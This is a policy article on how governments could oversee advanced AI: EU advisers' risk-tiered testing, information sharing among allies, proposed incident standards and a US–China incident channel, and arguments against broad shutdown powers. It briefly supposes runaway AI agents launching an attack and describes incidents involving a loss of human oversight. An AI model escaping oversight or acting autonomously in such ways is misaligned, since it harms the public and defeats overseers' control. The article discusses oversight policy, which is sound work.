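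Two of the Commission's official advisory groups, the European Group on Ethics and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, focused on enforcing the existing law. In their joint statement of 16 November 2026, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism), they warned against compromising current legislation and called for regulation to develop along with the technology. They also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and foreign actors that develop them. That would shorten the assess step if the AI Office still gets the models it needs to test.

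The advisers would let lower-risk uses of AI advance more quickly and reserve stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse. This is a sensible way to use a small staff, but a jump in capabilities can make a low-risk product high-risk after release, so somebody has to keep checking the products that passed easily.

### Warnings across borders

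Governments could also save time by sharing their findings. The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain* reports that the UK and Canada renewed their partnership on AI security in October 2026. They plan regular exchanges on new capabilities and will consider coordinated tests and staff exchanges. Governments can share sensitive reports through the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. UK AISI also announced an agreement with Australia's institute in May and a joint statement with Germany in June.

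Such channels can be fast because the partners already trust each other with secrets, but they exclude many countries. Telecompaper reports that the British government also wants to limit international information sharing under the cyber bill to the Five Eyes, Switzerland and the European Economic Area, which includes the EU. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Kenya belong to the international network of AI institutes but to none of these groups. The limit protects sensitive details about weaknesses in British systems. A warning about what a model can do usually needs fewer of those details, so the government could share it more widely.

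OpenAI has proposed common technical standards for classifying and reporting incidents, which the network of institutes would help develop. The standards would also require an immediate review after a loss of human oversight. InfoCom notes that each government would decide whether to adopt them, and that OpenAI does not intend them as a licensing system. Shared definitions would save officials from arguing during an emergency about whether an event counts as serious. But OpenAI would be helping to write the rules for its own products, and it has an interest in keeping them voluntary.

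Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board. Its name is similar to that of the Financial Stability Board, through which the G20 countries coordinate financial regulation and which sets standards but cannot force its members to apply them. A similar board for AI could give governments a permanent forum for comparing warnings, but a new international organisation takes years to set up and works slowly if every member must agree.

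In a smaller step, the US announced a channel between the US and Chinese governments for AI incidents, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026. If runaway AI agents launched an attack, the channel could help each government quickly establish that the other had not ordered it. But neither government has much reason to reveal a capability jump in its own country's models, because that would show a rival how far ahead they are. The channel is therefore more likely to help during an incident than to give early warning.

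### The case against new powers

Some opponents accept that AI is dangerous but still don't want to give governments more power over it. Officials can misjudge a test result, and a mistaken order deprives customers of a useful model. Fist and colleagues worry in particular that someone could misuse a new regulator, for example to concentrate power in a few companies. According to Mondaq's account of Britain's cyber bill, the bill strengthens the executive more than those who scrutinise it.

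Businesses also fear that regulation will make them less competitive. Carla Baker of the security company Palo Alto Networks welcomed the British government's focus on incident reporting, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but warned against "heavy-handed regulation". A duty to report within 24 hours takes some staff time, whereas an order to withdraw a model can cost weeks of revenue, as Anthropic found in June 2026. The competitiveness argument is therefore much stronger against broad shutdown powers than against reporting and audits.

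Governments can intervene even if the law stays as it is. The US Commerce Department did so in June, using export controls that Congress had not designed for the purpose. The Cato Institute, which generally opposes prescriptive regulation, criticises the White House accord for not explaining when, how and on what grounds the government may intervene. A narrower law could name the danger that justifies an order, require the government to publish its reasons and make the order expire after a few weeks unless a court extends it. Companies would then know better what to expect, and officials would not have to search for a usable power during an emergency.
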